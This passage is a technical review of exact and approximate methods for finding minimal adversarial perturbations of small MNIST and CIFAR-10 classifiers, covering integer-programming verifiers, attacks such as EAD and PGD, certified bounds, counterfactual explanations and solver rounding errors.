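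The smallest of these networks, with 500 hidden units, was the hardest to solve. More than half of those units could be either on or off within the radius, and the solver couldn't rule out any label in advance. On the CIFAR-10 network, the solver got the answer for more than half of the images from the ranges alone, without branching.

Training made these networks much easier to verify. All five were trained to resist small pixel changes, though this left the CIFAR-10 network misclassifying 73% of unaltered photographs. Tsay and colleagues trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way, with the same layers as Tjeng and colleagues' small convolutional network apart from the treatment of the image borders. At the same radius of 0.1, with an hour per image and one target label, the big-M program solved one problem on this network and the program with two groups solved five. Tjeng and colleagues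 settled every image in the MNIST test set for their robustly trained network, taking 3.5 seconds per image on average.

Changing the weights after training can also help. In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 90% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. This cut the mean time from 312 to 22 seconds and the undecided share from 16.5% to 0.8%, but raised the error on unaltered digits from 4.2% to 4.9%. The resulting proofs apply only to the modified network.

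More recent verifiers rely less on general-purpose solvers. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition, combines branch and bound with bound propagation, which Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin also uses. It runs these calculations on graphics processors, so it can bound many branches at once. The bounds are looser than those from a full integer program, but branching tightens them.

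*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent addition to α,β-CROWN. Existing versions usually compute the ranges of the hidden units once, at the start, because recomputing them in every branch would take too long. But each branch adds information. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier branches on a unit with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. In the branch where that unit is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5, so neither pixel can exceed 0.5.

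Zhou and colleagues use this information in two ways. The first, which needs less computation, shrinks the range of each pixel and recalculates the units' ranges. For another unit with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, this lowers the upper limit from 1.2 to 0.2. The second is more precise. It uses the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 directly and lowers the limit to −0.3, which proves that this unit is always off in the branch. With a single constraint, calculating this limit is again a fractional knapsack problem.

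On some test problems, their methods reduced the number of branches by 96%. In one comparison, their calculation took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy, even when stopped after ten simplex steps. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, the faster method can update the ranges in 0.3 seconds per branch, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

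### From a fixed radius to the closest adversarial digit

α,β-CROWN and Clip-and-Verify answer a yes-or-no question about a region chosen in advance. A binary search could turn such answers into a minimum L1 distance, but it has to end close to the minimum, where the questions are hardest. Far above the minimum, adversarial examples are plentiful and the verifier soon finds one. Far below it, most units are stable and a proof is quick. Just below the minimum, there is still no adversarial example to find, but the region is as large as it can be without containing one. If a verifier settles all distances below 2.5 and above 9 but runs out of time in between, it has shown only that the minimum lies somewhere from 2.5 to 9.

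In Tsay and colleagues' experiments, the problems quickly became harder to solve as the L1 radius grew. On the network with two layers of 100 units, the big-M program found the wrong label's largest possible lead for 92 of 100 problems at a radius of 2.5, but for only 38 at a radius of 5. When they asked for the minimum distance on a network of the same shape, it solved seven. On the network with two layers of 50 units, the program solved 97 problems at a radius of 10 but only 52 minimum-distance problems, even though only the minimum-distance runs had the tighter ranges from linear programs. Tsay and colleagues also chose the target labels differently, at random for the fixed-radius tests and by second-highest score for the minimum distances, so the counts don't isolate the effect of minimising the distance.

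The shape of the region is another obstacle. An L-infinity limit gives every pixel its own narrow range, which Zhou and colleagues' formulas require, while an L1 limit leaves these ranges wide. On one of Tsay and colleagues' convolutional MNIST networks, with 1,852 units, the big-M program settled 82 of 100 yes-or-no questions when every pixel could change by 0.05. When the total change was limited to 0.5, which is too little to turn one black pixel white, the program found the largest possible lead in only two of 100 cases. Finding the largest lead is harder than answering yes or no, so the shape of the region can't account for the whole difference.

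Zhou and colleagues' more precise method could in principle overcome this obstacle and compute ranges for an L1 region too. The method handles variables that have separate ranges and are also subject to linear constraints. An L1 region takes this form if each pixel change is split into an increase and a decrease, as in Yuan and colleagues' winning program. Each new variable then has its own fixed range, and the L1 limit becomes a single linear constraint on their sum. The verifier would still have to branch near the minimum, because the bounds of later layers are looser.

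## The altered digits and what they show about the network's sensitivity

The altered digits mostly look like the originals with a few stray dots. In Fischetti and Jo's pictures, changing two or three well-chosen pixels is often enough to make the network with 24 hidden units return the target label. The L1 distance favours a few large changes on any network, so these pictures don't by themselves show that the network's answer depends on a handful of pixels. Which pixels change also depends on the digit, the target label and the trained weights.

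### Where the pixels are and how many change

Fischetti and Jo don't describe where the changed pixels lie relative to the strokes, but a later bachelor's thesis from Aalto University gives a clue. *Reformulating deep neural networks as mathematical programming problems* (Linkola, 2023) ran the same search on a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and a test accuracy of 93.31%. A few pixels changed in each digit, most of them from black to white. Because the strokes are white on a black background, the attack mainly adds white dots outside the strokes and erases little of the strokes themselves. One likely reason is that black pixels have the most room to change.

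The pixels that fool the network seem to lie mostly where people write digits, rather than in the empty margin. Van Dijk, one of the three Rotterdam students, wrote a heuristic that switches one pixel at a time until the target label leads by 20%. One version could change any of the 784 pixels, and the other only those that already had ink in the digit or had an average brightness above 0.01 in the training pictures of the relevant label. Over 77 digits, the changed pixels formed the same overall pattern in both versions, and the average total change was only slightly higher in the restricted version (11.39, against 11.11). The exact optima may use somewhat different pixels from the heuristic's solutions.

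Two or three changed pixels may be unusually few. Zhu, another of the Rotterdam students, minimised the number of changed pixels directly on a network with the same three layers of eight units. The average over 100 digits was 8.50, and the solver proved every solution optimal, so minimising L1 instead could not have lowered that average. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Fischetti and Jo show only a selection of digits and don't report an average, and Zhu's network has different weights.

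The number of changed pixels also varies a lot from digit to digit. Koot, the third Rotterdam student, shows one altered digit for each target label, using a network with 46 hidden units. Only a few pixels had to change for the network to classify a 1 as a 6 or a 9 as a 4, while clearly more had to change for it to classify a 3 as an 8 or a 5 as a 0. Visual similarity can't fully explain the difference, because a 3 resembles an 8 about as much as a 9 resembles a 4.

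The target label's score on the original digit may matter more. In one of van Dijk's examples, that score was 66.5% of the highest score, and the solver found an altered digit at distance 3.4. In another, it was 4.6%, and the best altered digit the solver had found after 300 seconds was at distance 14.7.

When Fischetti and Jo limit each pixel's change to 0.2, many more pixels change, and Koot finds the same. For example, if a digit needs a total change of 2.5, that change must be spread over at least 13 pixels.

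### The same digits under other distances

Linkola also minimised the L2 distance for the same digits and network. Almost every pixel changed, but so slightly that the changes are hard to notice at a glance, whereas the dots from the L1 search are easy to spot. The L2 search took 107 seconds per digit on average, compared with 6.3 for L1.

Zhu compares all four distances on a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 9. The number of changed pixels rises from L0 to L1 to L2 to L-infinity, while the average change gets smaller. Over 100 digits, the largest pixel change in the L-infinity solutions averaged only 0.07, and Zhu had to rescale the pixel changes to make them visible in print.

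Zhu's numerical results for L2 must contain a mistake, however. Zhu reports average L2 distances between 11 and 17 for a network whose average L1 distance on the same digits was 7.7. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the square of a change is never larger than the change itself. A picture at L1 distance 7.7 has an L2 distance below 7.7, and the minimum L2 distance can't be higher than that. Linkola's pictures are better evidence of what minimising L2 does.

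### Pictures that maximise a hidden unit's output

When Fischetti and Jo search for the picture that maximises a hidden unit's output, they don't start from a digit or minimise a distance, so all 784 pixels can take any brightness. Researchers make such pictures hoping to find that a unit responds to something recognisable, such as a curve or a horizontal stroke, but Fischetti and Jo could not recognise any pattern in theirs. The solver proved the pictures optimal, so the lack of a recognisable pattern is not the result of a poor search.

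For a unit in the first layer, the speckle may arise because the picture depends on the signs of the weights but not their sizes. The unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the picture that maximizes it makes every pixel with a positive weight white and every pixel with a negative weight black. A weight of 0.001 produces a white pixel just as a weight of 1 does. Near the border, where the training digits have almost no ink, training hardly moves the weights from their random starting values, so the pixels there come out black or white at random. Units in later layers are also weighted sums of the pixels within each linear region, so the same speckle can appear in their pictures.

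A picture without a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to a shape. A single linear constraint could limit the picture's total brightness. For a first-layer unit, only the pixels with the largest positive weights would then turn white, and any shape they form would be easier to see.

Like Fischetti and Jo, Koot found no patterns in these pictures, but Van Dijk sees a slight curve in one and a roughly circular group of dark pixels in another. People easily see shapes in noise, so a fair test would mix these pictures with ones made from an untrained network and ask people to tell them apart.

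Van Dijk also found more scattered pixels in a picture of one unit from a network with 54 hidden units, and took this as an illustration of overfitting. But a picture of one unit can't show overfitting, which means that a network does much better on its training data than on new data. The larger network scored higher on the test digits, at 95% against 93% for the smaller one.

Results differed between the two theses that maximised the output for a whole digit. Van Dijk's picture for the digit 1 shows no clear pattern, and van Dijk noticed that such pictures can also produce high outputs for other digits. Maximising the output for 1 minus all the other outputs gave more of a pattern, but still not a recognisable 1. Linkola's pictures are noisy, but many clearly resemble the intended digit. Linkola's network has a wider first layer, with 32 units instead of eight, and no ReLU on its outputs.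 Either difference might explain the clearer pictures, but so might chance, since each student made these pictures from a single network.

### From changed pixels to sensitivity

Fischetti and Jo regard adversarial digits as the most intriguing use of their model, because optimal solutions can reveal "hidden weaknesses" in a network. They also hope that extra constraints will help researchers study what a network has learned.

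There is a good case for both claims. When a heuristic attack changes three particular pixels, the choice of pixels may depend as much on the attack's method as on the network. An optimal solution doesn't have this problem, since no picture that meets the conditions is closer to the original. It can also reveal a sensitive pixel that the gradient misses, as in the two-pixel example.

Adding constraints to the search can test whether the network is more sensitive to extra ink or to missing ink on a given digit. We would find the closest adversarial digit twice, once allowing the solver only to add ink and once allowing it only to erase ink, and compare the two minimum distances. Fischetti and Jo don't run this kind of comparison.

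If three dots make the network read a 0 as a 5 while people still see a 0, the network must be separating the two digits differently from people. It seems safe to assume that people still see the 0 despite three dots. It is less clear that they would still see the original digit after a total change of 14.7, because the pixels of a typical MNIST digit add up to only about 100 units of brightness. None of these studies asked people to read the altered digits.

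Ink in those three pixels would change the network's answer, so the network is sensitive to them, but we can't infer that it normally uses them to recognise a 0. If they are black in the original, they add nothing to any first-layer sum, because each weight is multiplied by zero.

The small number of changed pixels also depends on the distance being minimized, not just on the network. On Linkola's network, the answer changes if a few pixels change a lot or if nearly all of them change a little. Comparing the L1 and L2 solutions for the same digit would help to separate the effect of the distance from that of the network. In the earlier linear example, the L2 solution changed pixels P and Q most, and L1 selected the same two. If the largest L2 changes on a trained network also fall on the pixels that L1 selects, those pixels have unusually strong effects. A second comparison would change the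 same number of randomly chosen pixels by the same amounts. Fischetti and Jo point out that their changes look very different from random noise, but they don't report how often random changes of that size fool the network.

#### Other targets and other solutions

The target label is set by adding five to the true digit, an arbitrary choice unrelated to which digits the network tends to confuse. Linkola expects that a target with an already high output would need less change. Running the search for all nine wrong labels would test this, and would take about five seconds per digit on the network with 24 hidden units. Comparing the nine results would also show whether the same pixels matter for every label.

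Several adversarial digits may also be equally close to the original, and the solver normally returns only one of them. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a classifier with three yes/no inputs, which can be read as black or white pixels. The classifier returns label 1 if pixel 3 is white or if pixels 1 and 2 are both white, and label 0 otherwise. A picture with only pixel 1 white gets label 0. Turning either pixel 2 or pixel 3 white changes the label, so someone who saw only the solution that changes pixel 2 would not learn that pixel 3 matters.

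One philosophical account of what "would need to change" means requires a full answer to cover all the closest alternatives, here a change to pixel 2 or a change to pixel 3. Ignatiev and his co-authors warn that listing them all can take a great deal of computation, and that there may be infinitely many. This can happen when pixels can be grey, because if two pixels have exactly the same effect, the solver can divide the change between them in any proportion without affecting the total. Exact ties are probably rare in trained networks, but near ties are enough to make the choice of pixels uninformative.

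A check that needs less computation is to hold one changed pixel at its original brightness and solve again. In the linear example with pixels P and Q, the minimum total change was 1.25. It rises to about 1.67 without P, because the solver has to use Q and a weaker pixel, but only to about 1.33 without Q. P is therefore hard to replace, while a weaker pixel can replace Q with little extra change. The check takes one extra search per changed pixel, and each search is slightly easier than the original because it has one fewer pixel to choose from.

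#### Other digits and other networks

Each solution applies to one picture and one set of weights. To learn about the network as a whole, we could run the search on several hundred digits and count how often each pixel changes, then repeat the count on networks trained from different random starting weights. If the same pixels change often in one network but not in the others, that would suggest a weakness specific to that network. If they change often in all the networks, the training data or training method is the more likely cause. On the smallest network, a thousand searches would take about ten minutes.

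Koot and Zhu retrained networks with 24 hidden units on altered digits carrying their correct labels. Koot added between 3,000 and 12,000 altered digits to the 60,000 training pictures, and the average minimum distance to an adversarial example fell from 6.12 to between 4.48 and 5.67. If the altered digits had exposed a few specific faults, retraining might have removed them and increased this distance. Koot suspects that the added digits all concentrate on the same limited set of pixels, and suggests repeating the process several times to reach other pixels.

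Zhu added altered digits to the training set 1,000 at a time. The average L1 distance fell by 10% after retraining on L1 solutions, but rose by 5.6% after retraining on L-infinity solutions. Zhu's explanation is that the network learns to recognise particular dots from the L1 solutions, whereas the shape of the digit remains the most useful thing to learn from the L-infinity solutions.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither thesis counts which pixels the solver changed before and after retraining. Both theses also use only one trained network per setting. The three students' ordinary networks with 24 hidden units have average minimum distances of 6.1, 7.7 and 8.7, a wider spread than any effect of retraining. Some of that spread may come from using different test digits, but the apparent effects of retraining could still be due to the random starting weights.

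Zhu also tested the retrained networks on altered digits that were not in the training data. The networks classified between 8.6% and 12.5% of these correctly, even when they had trained on 1,000 digits of the same kind. This might mean that retraining hardly helps, but accuracy so close to random guessing (about 10%) could also come from an error in storing or labelling the altered digits.

The networks are small and only 93% to 96% accurate on test digits, so many of the digits they classify correctly are probably close to being misclassified. Larger networks can misclassify fewer than 1%. Exact L1 searches rarely finish on networks that large, but any attack that succeeds by changing a few pixels is enough to show that they can be fooled this way.

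### Adversarial changes and explanations

An adversarial digit can also serve as a counterfactual explanation of the network's decision. Such an explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change, such as how much higher an income would have earned a loan. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples come from the same optimisation problem, which balances the distance from the original input against the distance from the desired output. In this sense, the closest adversarial digit shows what would have made the network read a 5, but it doesn't explain why the network read a 0.

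One strict way to answer the second question is to find a small set of pixel values that guarantees the label 0, whatever the other pixels are. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, define an explanation as a set of this kind from which nothing can be left out. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees some other label. The three-pixel classifier has two explanations for label 0:

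- pixels 1 and 3 are black
- pixels 2 and 3 are black

It also has two counterexamples:

- pixel 3 is white
- pixels 1 and 2 are white

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample in at least one pixel. Otherwise a single picture could satisfy both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels. Each list also determines the other, because the explanations are the smallest consistent sets of pixel values that contradict all the counterexamples, and vice versa. The 2019 paper proves this duality for any classifier that gives each input exactly one label.

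We can also use the counterexamples to find the closest adversarial picture. Starting from the picture with only pixel 1 white, we apply each counterexample and leave the other pixels unchanged. The first turns pixel 3 white. The second requires pixels 1 and 2 to be white, but pixel 1 already is, so only pixel 2 changes. These are the two single-pixel changes found earlier. For digits with many grey levels, the complete list of counterexamples would be far too long to write out, so searching directly for the closest picture is more practical.

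#### What three changed pixels prove

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the first duality from a second, which concerns a single picture. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose original values guarantee the label. For the picture with only pixel 1 white, this is the set of pixels 2 and 3. A contrastive set is a minimal set of pixels that can change the label while all the others stay as they are. Pixel 2 alone is one such set, and pixel 3 alone is another. The explanations are the minimal sets that contain at least one pixel from every contrastive set, and the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that contain at least one pixel from every explanation.

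*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the pixels changed in any adversarial example are enough on their own to change the label, although some may be unnecessary. So if changing pixels a, b and c fools the network, any set of pixels whose values guarantee the original label must include at least one of the three. This holds exactly, whether or not the change was the smallest possible. It also answers the earlier worry about black pixels, because the label may depend on their staying black even though they add nothing to the first-layer sums.

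One adversarial example doesn't give the whole explanation. Suppose the contrastive sets for a digit are {a, b, c}, {a, d} and {e}. The smallest explanation is {a, e}, which contains a pixel from each set. We could not have known from the first set alone that e was necessary.

Finding the smallest explanation from a list of contrastive sets is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that integer-programming solvers and similar tools can do it in practice, often faster than searching for the explanation directly. Small contrastive sets help most because they leave fewer pixels to choose from. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) similarly speeds up the search for text classifiers by using adversarial changes to only a few words. L1 solutions should be useful for digits for the same reason.

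An explanation that must hold for every setting of the other pixels may need to include much of the digit. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) therefore considers only changes within a given distance, and the duality still holds. For changes smaller than the minimum adversarial distortion, the label stays the same even if no pixel is held fixed. Suppose only one adversarial digit lies exactly at that distance, and it changes pixels a, b and c. Holding any one of these pixels at its original brightness is then enough to keep the label from changing. If a second adversarial digit at the same distance changes only d and e, we have to hold one pixel from each group.

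#### Guaranteeing the new label

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) also examine which parts of the altered picture are necessary for the new label. Their explanations divide the pixels into three groups: some take new values, some keep their original values, and the rest can take any value without changing the new prediction. In the three-pixel example, turning pixel 3 white guarantees label 1 whatever the other two pixels are. Turning pixel 2 white guarantees label 1 only if pixel 1 stays white, though pixel 3 can take any value. Each change alters one pixel, but the first works on more pictures.

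Ignatiev and colleagues test the method on ReLU networks, using an integer-programming solver, and on classifiers that combine many decision trees. They report that it is efficient enough for practical use. It generally changes no more features than popular tools that return a single altered input, and its guarantee covers a whole set of inputs.

The method would probably leave few pixels free if applied to the closest adversarial digit. The solver stops changing the digit once the target label has the required lead, so a fairly small change elsewhere could undo the misclassification. Requiring a larger lead would move the altered digit further from the original, but its new label might then depend on fewer of the unchanged pixels.

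## Checking the minimum against attacks, certified bounds and rounding errors

A reported minimum distance of 3.0 means that some picture at that distance fools the network and that no closer picture does. An attack could refute the second claim by finding a picture at distance 2.8 that fools the network. A certificate proves that no picture within a given distance fools the network, so a certificate for a distance of 3.2 would refute the first claim. If the network is too large for an exact search, we may only be able to get an upper bound from an attack and a lower bound from a certificate.

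The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same definition of a misread picture. Fischetti and Jo require the target label to score at least 20% higher than every other label, so an attack that stops as soon as the label changes may find a picture closer to the original without contradicting their result.

### The elastic-net attack

Fischetti and Jo present their changes, a few strong dots, as unlike those of standard attacks. But many standard attacks of the time aimed for a small L2 or L-infinity distance, which spreads the change over many pixels. The elastic-net attack (EAD), which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published in 2017, is a better comparison because it also looks for small L1 changes. It is a heuristic that tries to minimise

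c × (shortfall of the target label) + β × (L1 distance) + (L2 distance)²

The shortfall is how far the target label's score falls below the highest other score, and it is zero once the target's score is the highest. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the best picture that fools the network. The constant β sets the weight of the L1 distance.

Each step of the attack has two parts. The first follows the gradient of the shortfall and the squared L2 distance, which usually changes nearly every pixel a little. The second moves every pixel back towards its original brightness by a fixed amount, or all the way if it has changed by less than that. If the amount is 0.05, changes of 0.30, 0.04 and −0.02 become 0.25, 0 and 0.

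A heuristic attack can also produce sparse changes if it penalises the L1 distance, while Linkola's exact L2 search changed almost every pixel. The few dots in Fischetti and Jo's pictures therefore come from their choice of distance, not from solving the problem to optimality.

EAD wouldn't always find the smallest L1 change even if it minimised its own objective perfectly, because the squared L2 term is smaller when the change is spread over more pixels. In the earlier linear classifier, the gap is 0.6, and pixel P has an effect of 0.5, pixel Q has 0.4 and eight others have 0.3 each. The smallest L1 change that closes the gap is 1.25, in P and Q alone. Closing it with the lowest elastic-net penalty at β = 0.1 changes all ten pixels, by a total of 1.73. At β = 3 it changes only P and Q, by 0.88 and 0.40, for a total of 1.28, which is close to the minimum.

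EAD can get stuck like other gradient attacks. In the two-pixel network, if it starts from the original picture, it never changes the first pixel and stops at a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

More recent L1 attacks are stronger. In *Mind the Box* (2021), Croce and Hein point out that earlier gradient attacks handled the limits on pixel brightness badly. An L1 budget of 12 would let one pixel change by 12, but no pixel can change by more than 1. If an attack applies the budget first and then cuts off the impossible part, the remaining change is smaller than the budget allows. Croce and Hein's attack applies both limits at every step, and they found that earlier papers had overestimated how well their networks resist L1 changes. Their tests measure how many images an attack succeeds on within a fixed budget, not how close it comes to the minimum distance, but EAD results from 2018 probably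 still understate what a good L1 attack can do now.

### Dividing the score gap by the steepest slope

The simplest certificate takes one division. Let g be the true label's score minus the target label's score, so that the target catches up when g reaches zero. Suppose that changing one pixel by a small amount never changes g by more than L times that amount, whatever the picture. If we move in a straight line from the original picture to an altered one, each unit of L1 distance then lowers g by at most L. Since g has to fall from its original value to zero or below,

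L1 distance ≥ g(original) / L

In the two-pixel network, label A always scores 0.6 and label B scores 0.2 on the original picture, so g is 0.4. The first pixel has a slope of 4 when its hidden unit is on, and the second pixel has a slope of 1, so L is 4 and the certified distance is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. The true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because it uses the first pixel's slope of 4 from the start, but that pixel has no effect until it has risen by 0.1.

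The largest single-pixel slope is a special case of the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change within a region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that this constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region. For the L1 distance, the dual norm is the largest slope of any one pixel. The proof has to deal with kinks, where a ReLU network's gradient doesn't exist and software that applies the ordinary chain rule can return a wrong slope. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1, but the PyTorch library calculates a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis show that such errors can occur only in networks with exceptional weights.

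If we only need to cover pictures within a distance r, we can let L be the largest slope among those pictures. The certified distance is then the smaller of r and g / L, because the slope might be larger outside the region. This doesn't improve the certified distance for the two-pixel network. Within a distance of 0.1, the hidden unit stays off and the largest slope is 1, so g / L is 0.4, but r limits the certified distance to 0.1. In any larger region, the largest slope is 4 again, so g / L is also 0.1.

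#### Finding the steepest slope

Jordan and Dimakis calculate the largest slope exactly with a mixed-integer program. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound on the slope still gives a valid certificate. They also prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the slope within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. If a network is small enough for their program, we can probably search for the closest adversarial example directly. For larger networks, a quick overestimate of the slope is more useful.

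Weng and colleagues calculate such an overestimate with Fast-Lip. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds a fixed amount to a pixel's slope when it is on and nothing when it is off. Suppose the units that are always on add 1 in total, and two units that could be on or off add 3 and −2 when they are on. The slope then lies between −1 and 4, so Fast-Lip uses 4. If no picture in the region turns the first of these two units on and the second off, the true largest slope is lower, and the certificate is valid but weaker than necessary. For deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats this calculation layer by layer, and the overestimates build up.

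Fast-Lip chooses the worst combination of units separately for each pixel, although one picture can only have one combination. This loosens the bound for the L2 and L-infinity distances, because the dual norm adds up contributions from all the pixels, but not for L1, where only the steepest pixel counts. This may be why Fast-Lip compares better with Weng and colleagues' other method, Fast-Lin, under L1 than under the other distances.

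Fast-Lin bounds the scores within a region instead of their slopes, and a binary search then finds the largest region in which those bounds guarantee that the true label has the highest score. In the two-pixel network it reaches the true minimum of 0.2, because it uses the upper side of the triangle, which is tight enough there. This result depends on the example, and neither method is better in general.

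#### Using the limits on brightness

Weng and colleagues define their regions by distance alone, so their certificates also cover pictures with impossible brightnesses. This weakens the L1 certificates in particular. Suppose the gap is 6, one pixel has a largest slope of 2 and all the others have 1. The simple certificate is 6 / 2 = 3, the distance at which the steepest pixel alone would close the gap. But that pixel can change by at most 1, which closes only 2 of the gap. Closing the remaining 4 takes a total change of at least 4 in the other pixels, so the certified distance rises from 3 to 5.

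This is the same ranking that solves the linear classifier, but it uses each pixel's largest slope instead of its fixed effect. It needs almost no extra work because Fast-Lip already bounds every pixel's slope. The improvement depends on how much steeper the top pixel is than the next few. If many pixels are almost equally steep, the limits on brightness make little difference.

### How far apart the bounds are in practice

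In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared their certificates with EAD on 100 MNIST digits, each with a randomly chosen target label. The table gives the average L1 distances. CLEVER, an earlier method, estimates the largest slope from a sample of pictures. The sample may miss the steepest point, so the result is not a certificate.

| Network | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Best bound from linear programs | CLEVER estimate | EAD attack |
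|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two layers of 20 | 3.93 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 5.86 | 11.48 |
| three layers of 20 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 3.57 | 4.99 | 10.72 |
| two layers of 1,024 | 3.88 | 5.10 | 4.47 | 7.42 | 17.26 |
| three layers of 1,024 | 2.60 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 7.22 | 17.80 |

On the smallest network, the true average minimum must lie between 4.86 and 11.48, so the upper bound is 2.4 times the lower bound. For three layers of 20 units, the range is 3.57 to 10.72, a ratio of 3.0. The ratio rises to 3.4 and 6.1 for the two larger networks. Extra depth widens the range mainly by reducing the certified lower bounds, while the distances that EAD finds hardly change.

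These certificates are still much better than the oldest kind, which multiplies one number for the size of each layer's weights. On the networks with 1,024 units per layer, that method certifies average distances of only 0.36 and 0.01. It assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can, but a single change is unlikely to be amplified that much by every layer.

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact minimum for the same digits and target labels on the two networks with 20 units per layer, leaving out digits that the networks already misread. (They describe these networks as having two and three hidden layers, whereas Weng and colleagues also count the output layer.) The true minimum was well above the best certified bound, and the gap was larger for the deeper network. For L1, the exact search took about as long as the most thorough linear-programming bound. There is therefore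 little reason to settle for a certified bound on networks this small.

For the L-infinity distance, Weng and colleagues also give exact minima from Reluplex, so we can calculate how far the certified bounds are below the minimum and how far the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack are above it.

| Network | Best certified bound | Exact minimum | Attack | Error of the bound | Error of the attack |
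|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two layers of 20 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 59% too low | 4% too high |
| three layers of 20 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 64% too low | 19% too high |

Here the attack came much closer to the true minimum than the certificates did. EAD may have done worse under L1, since exact L1 minima for other small MNIST networks are mostly lower than the distances it found. Tjeng and Tedrake found averages of 7.36 and 7.74 for their two networks. The averages in the three Rotterdam theses, for networks with 24 hidden units, lie between 6.1 and 8.7, even though the target label had to lead by 20%. If the minima for Weng and colleagues' small networks were in the same range, EAD's distances would be roughly 20% to 90% too high. This is only a rough guess, because the digits, target labels and weights all differ.

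Averages also hide how widely the minimum varies. For one of Tjeng and Tedrake's networks, the exact minimum ranged from 0.40 to 38.4, with a median of 6.4. A few large values can dominate the average, so it is better to compare an attack with the exact minimum digit by digit.

An attack's upper bound is also poor if the attack is limited to certain kinds of change. When Tjeng and Tedrake allowed only blurring, the average minimum L1 distances were 66.6 and 70.9, counting only the target labels that some blur could produce. An attack limited to blurring would overestimate the unrestricted minimum by a factor of about nine.

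### Adversarial examples that a strong attack misses

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used attack for a fixed radius. It takes many steps along the gradient and moves the picture back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact method on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits. They used the network with 4,804 ReLU units trained to resist small changes, and each pixel could change by at most 0.1.

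The exact method found an image that the network misreads within the allowed region for 438 digits (4.38%), including digits that the network misreads without any change. PGD found 411 of these and missed 27. The best earlier certificate for this network left 582 digits without a guarantee, 144 of which were in fact safe, so the attack's error was again smaller than the certificate's.

To find out which examples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the digits by their exact minimum distance and ran PGD once on each, from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the radius the network had been trained to withstand. They suggest that PGD succeeds only if the gradient at its starting point leads to an adversarial example. When the closest adversarial example lies near the edge of the allowed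 region, fewer starting points are likely to lead to one.

More starting points should recover some of these cases. But if we estimate the minimum distance by trying PGD with larger and larger radii and recording the first one that succeeds, our estimate will tend to be too high, because PGD is least reliable when the radius is only slightly above the true minimum.

PGD can also make comparisons between networks misleading. At the same exact minimum distance, it usually succeeded less often on networks trained to withstand larger changes, so such a network could appear safer than another with equally close adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues obtained these results using the L-infinity distance, and L1 attacks may miss different examples.

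An exact method that runs out of time can leave a wider range for the share of vulnerable digits than a fast attack and a fast certificate do together. Tjeng and colleagues settled every digit with the commercial solver Gurobi, but with the open-source solver GLPK they could establish only that between 3.50% and 7.30% of the digits were vulnerable. PGD and the earlier certificate together give a narrower range, from 4.11% to 5.82%. Cbc, another open-source solver, gave a still narrower range, from 4.30% to 4.82%.

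### Solver tolerances and large constants

Solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they have to accept small violations of the constraints. By default, CPLEX and Gurobi treat a binary variable as 0 or 1 if it is within 0.00001 of that value. A constraint that multiplies the variable by a large constant M also multiplies this error, which can make it serious.

Suppose we set M⁺ to 40,000 instead of 1.6 in the two-pixel network. The solver can treat z = 0.99999 as 1 and count the hidden unit as off, but the constraint h₁ ≤ M⁺(1 − z) then lets the unit output up to 40,000 × 0.00001 = 0.4 instead of 0. On the original picture, this can raise B's score from 0.2 to 0.6, which ties with A. The solver could then report that the network misreads the unaltered picture, at a distance of zero. With the correct constant of 1.6, the false output is at most 0.000016. Tight ranges therefore make the answer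 more reliable as well as faster to find.

We can easily detect this error by running the network itself on the solver's picture and checking whether it returns the target label. The error can't make the minimum appear too large, because it only adds false solutions to the true ones.

Errors in the other direction are harder to detect. Rounding may lead the solver to discard a branch that contains a closer adversarial example. A constant M from an earlier optimisation may also be slightly too small, so the program excludes some real pictures. Adding a small safety margin to every M prevents the second error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) warns that heuristics inside integer-programming solvers can make supposedly exact results wrong, and cites work by Zombori and colleagues (2021) on exploiting a solver's numerical errors.

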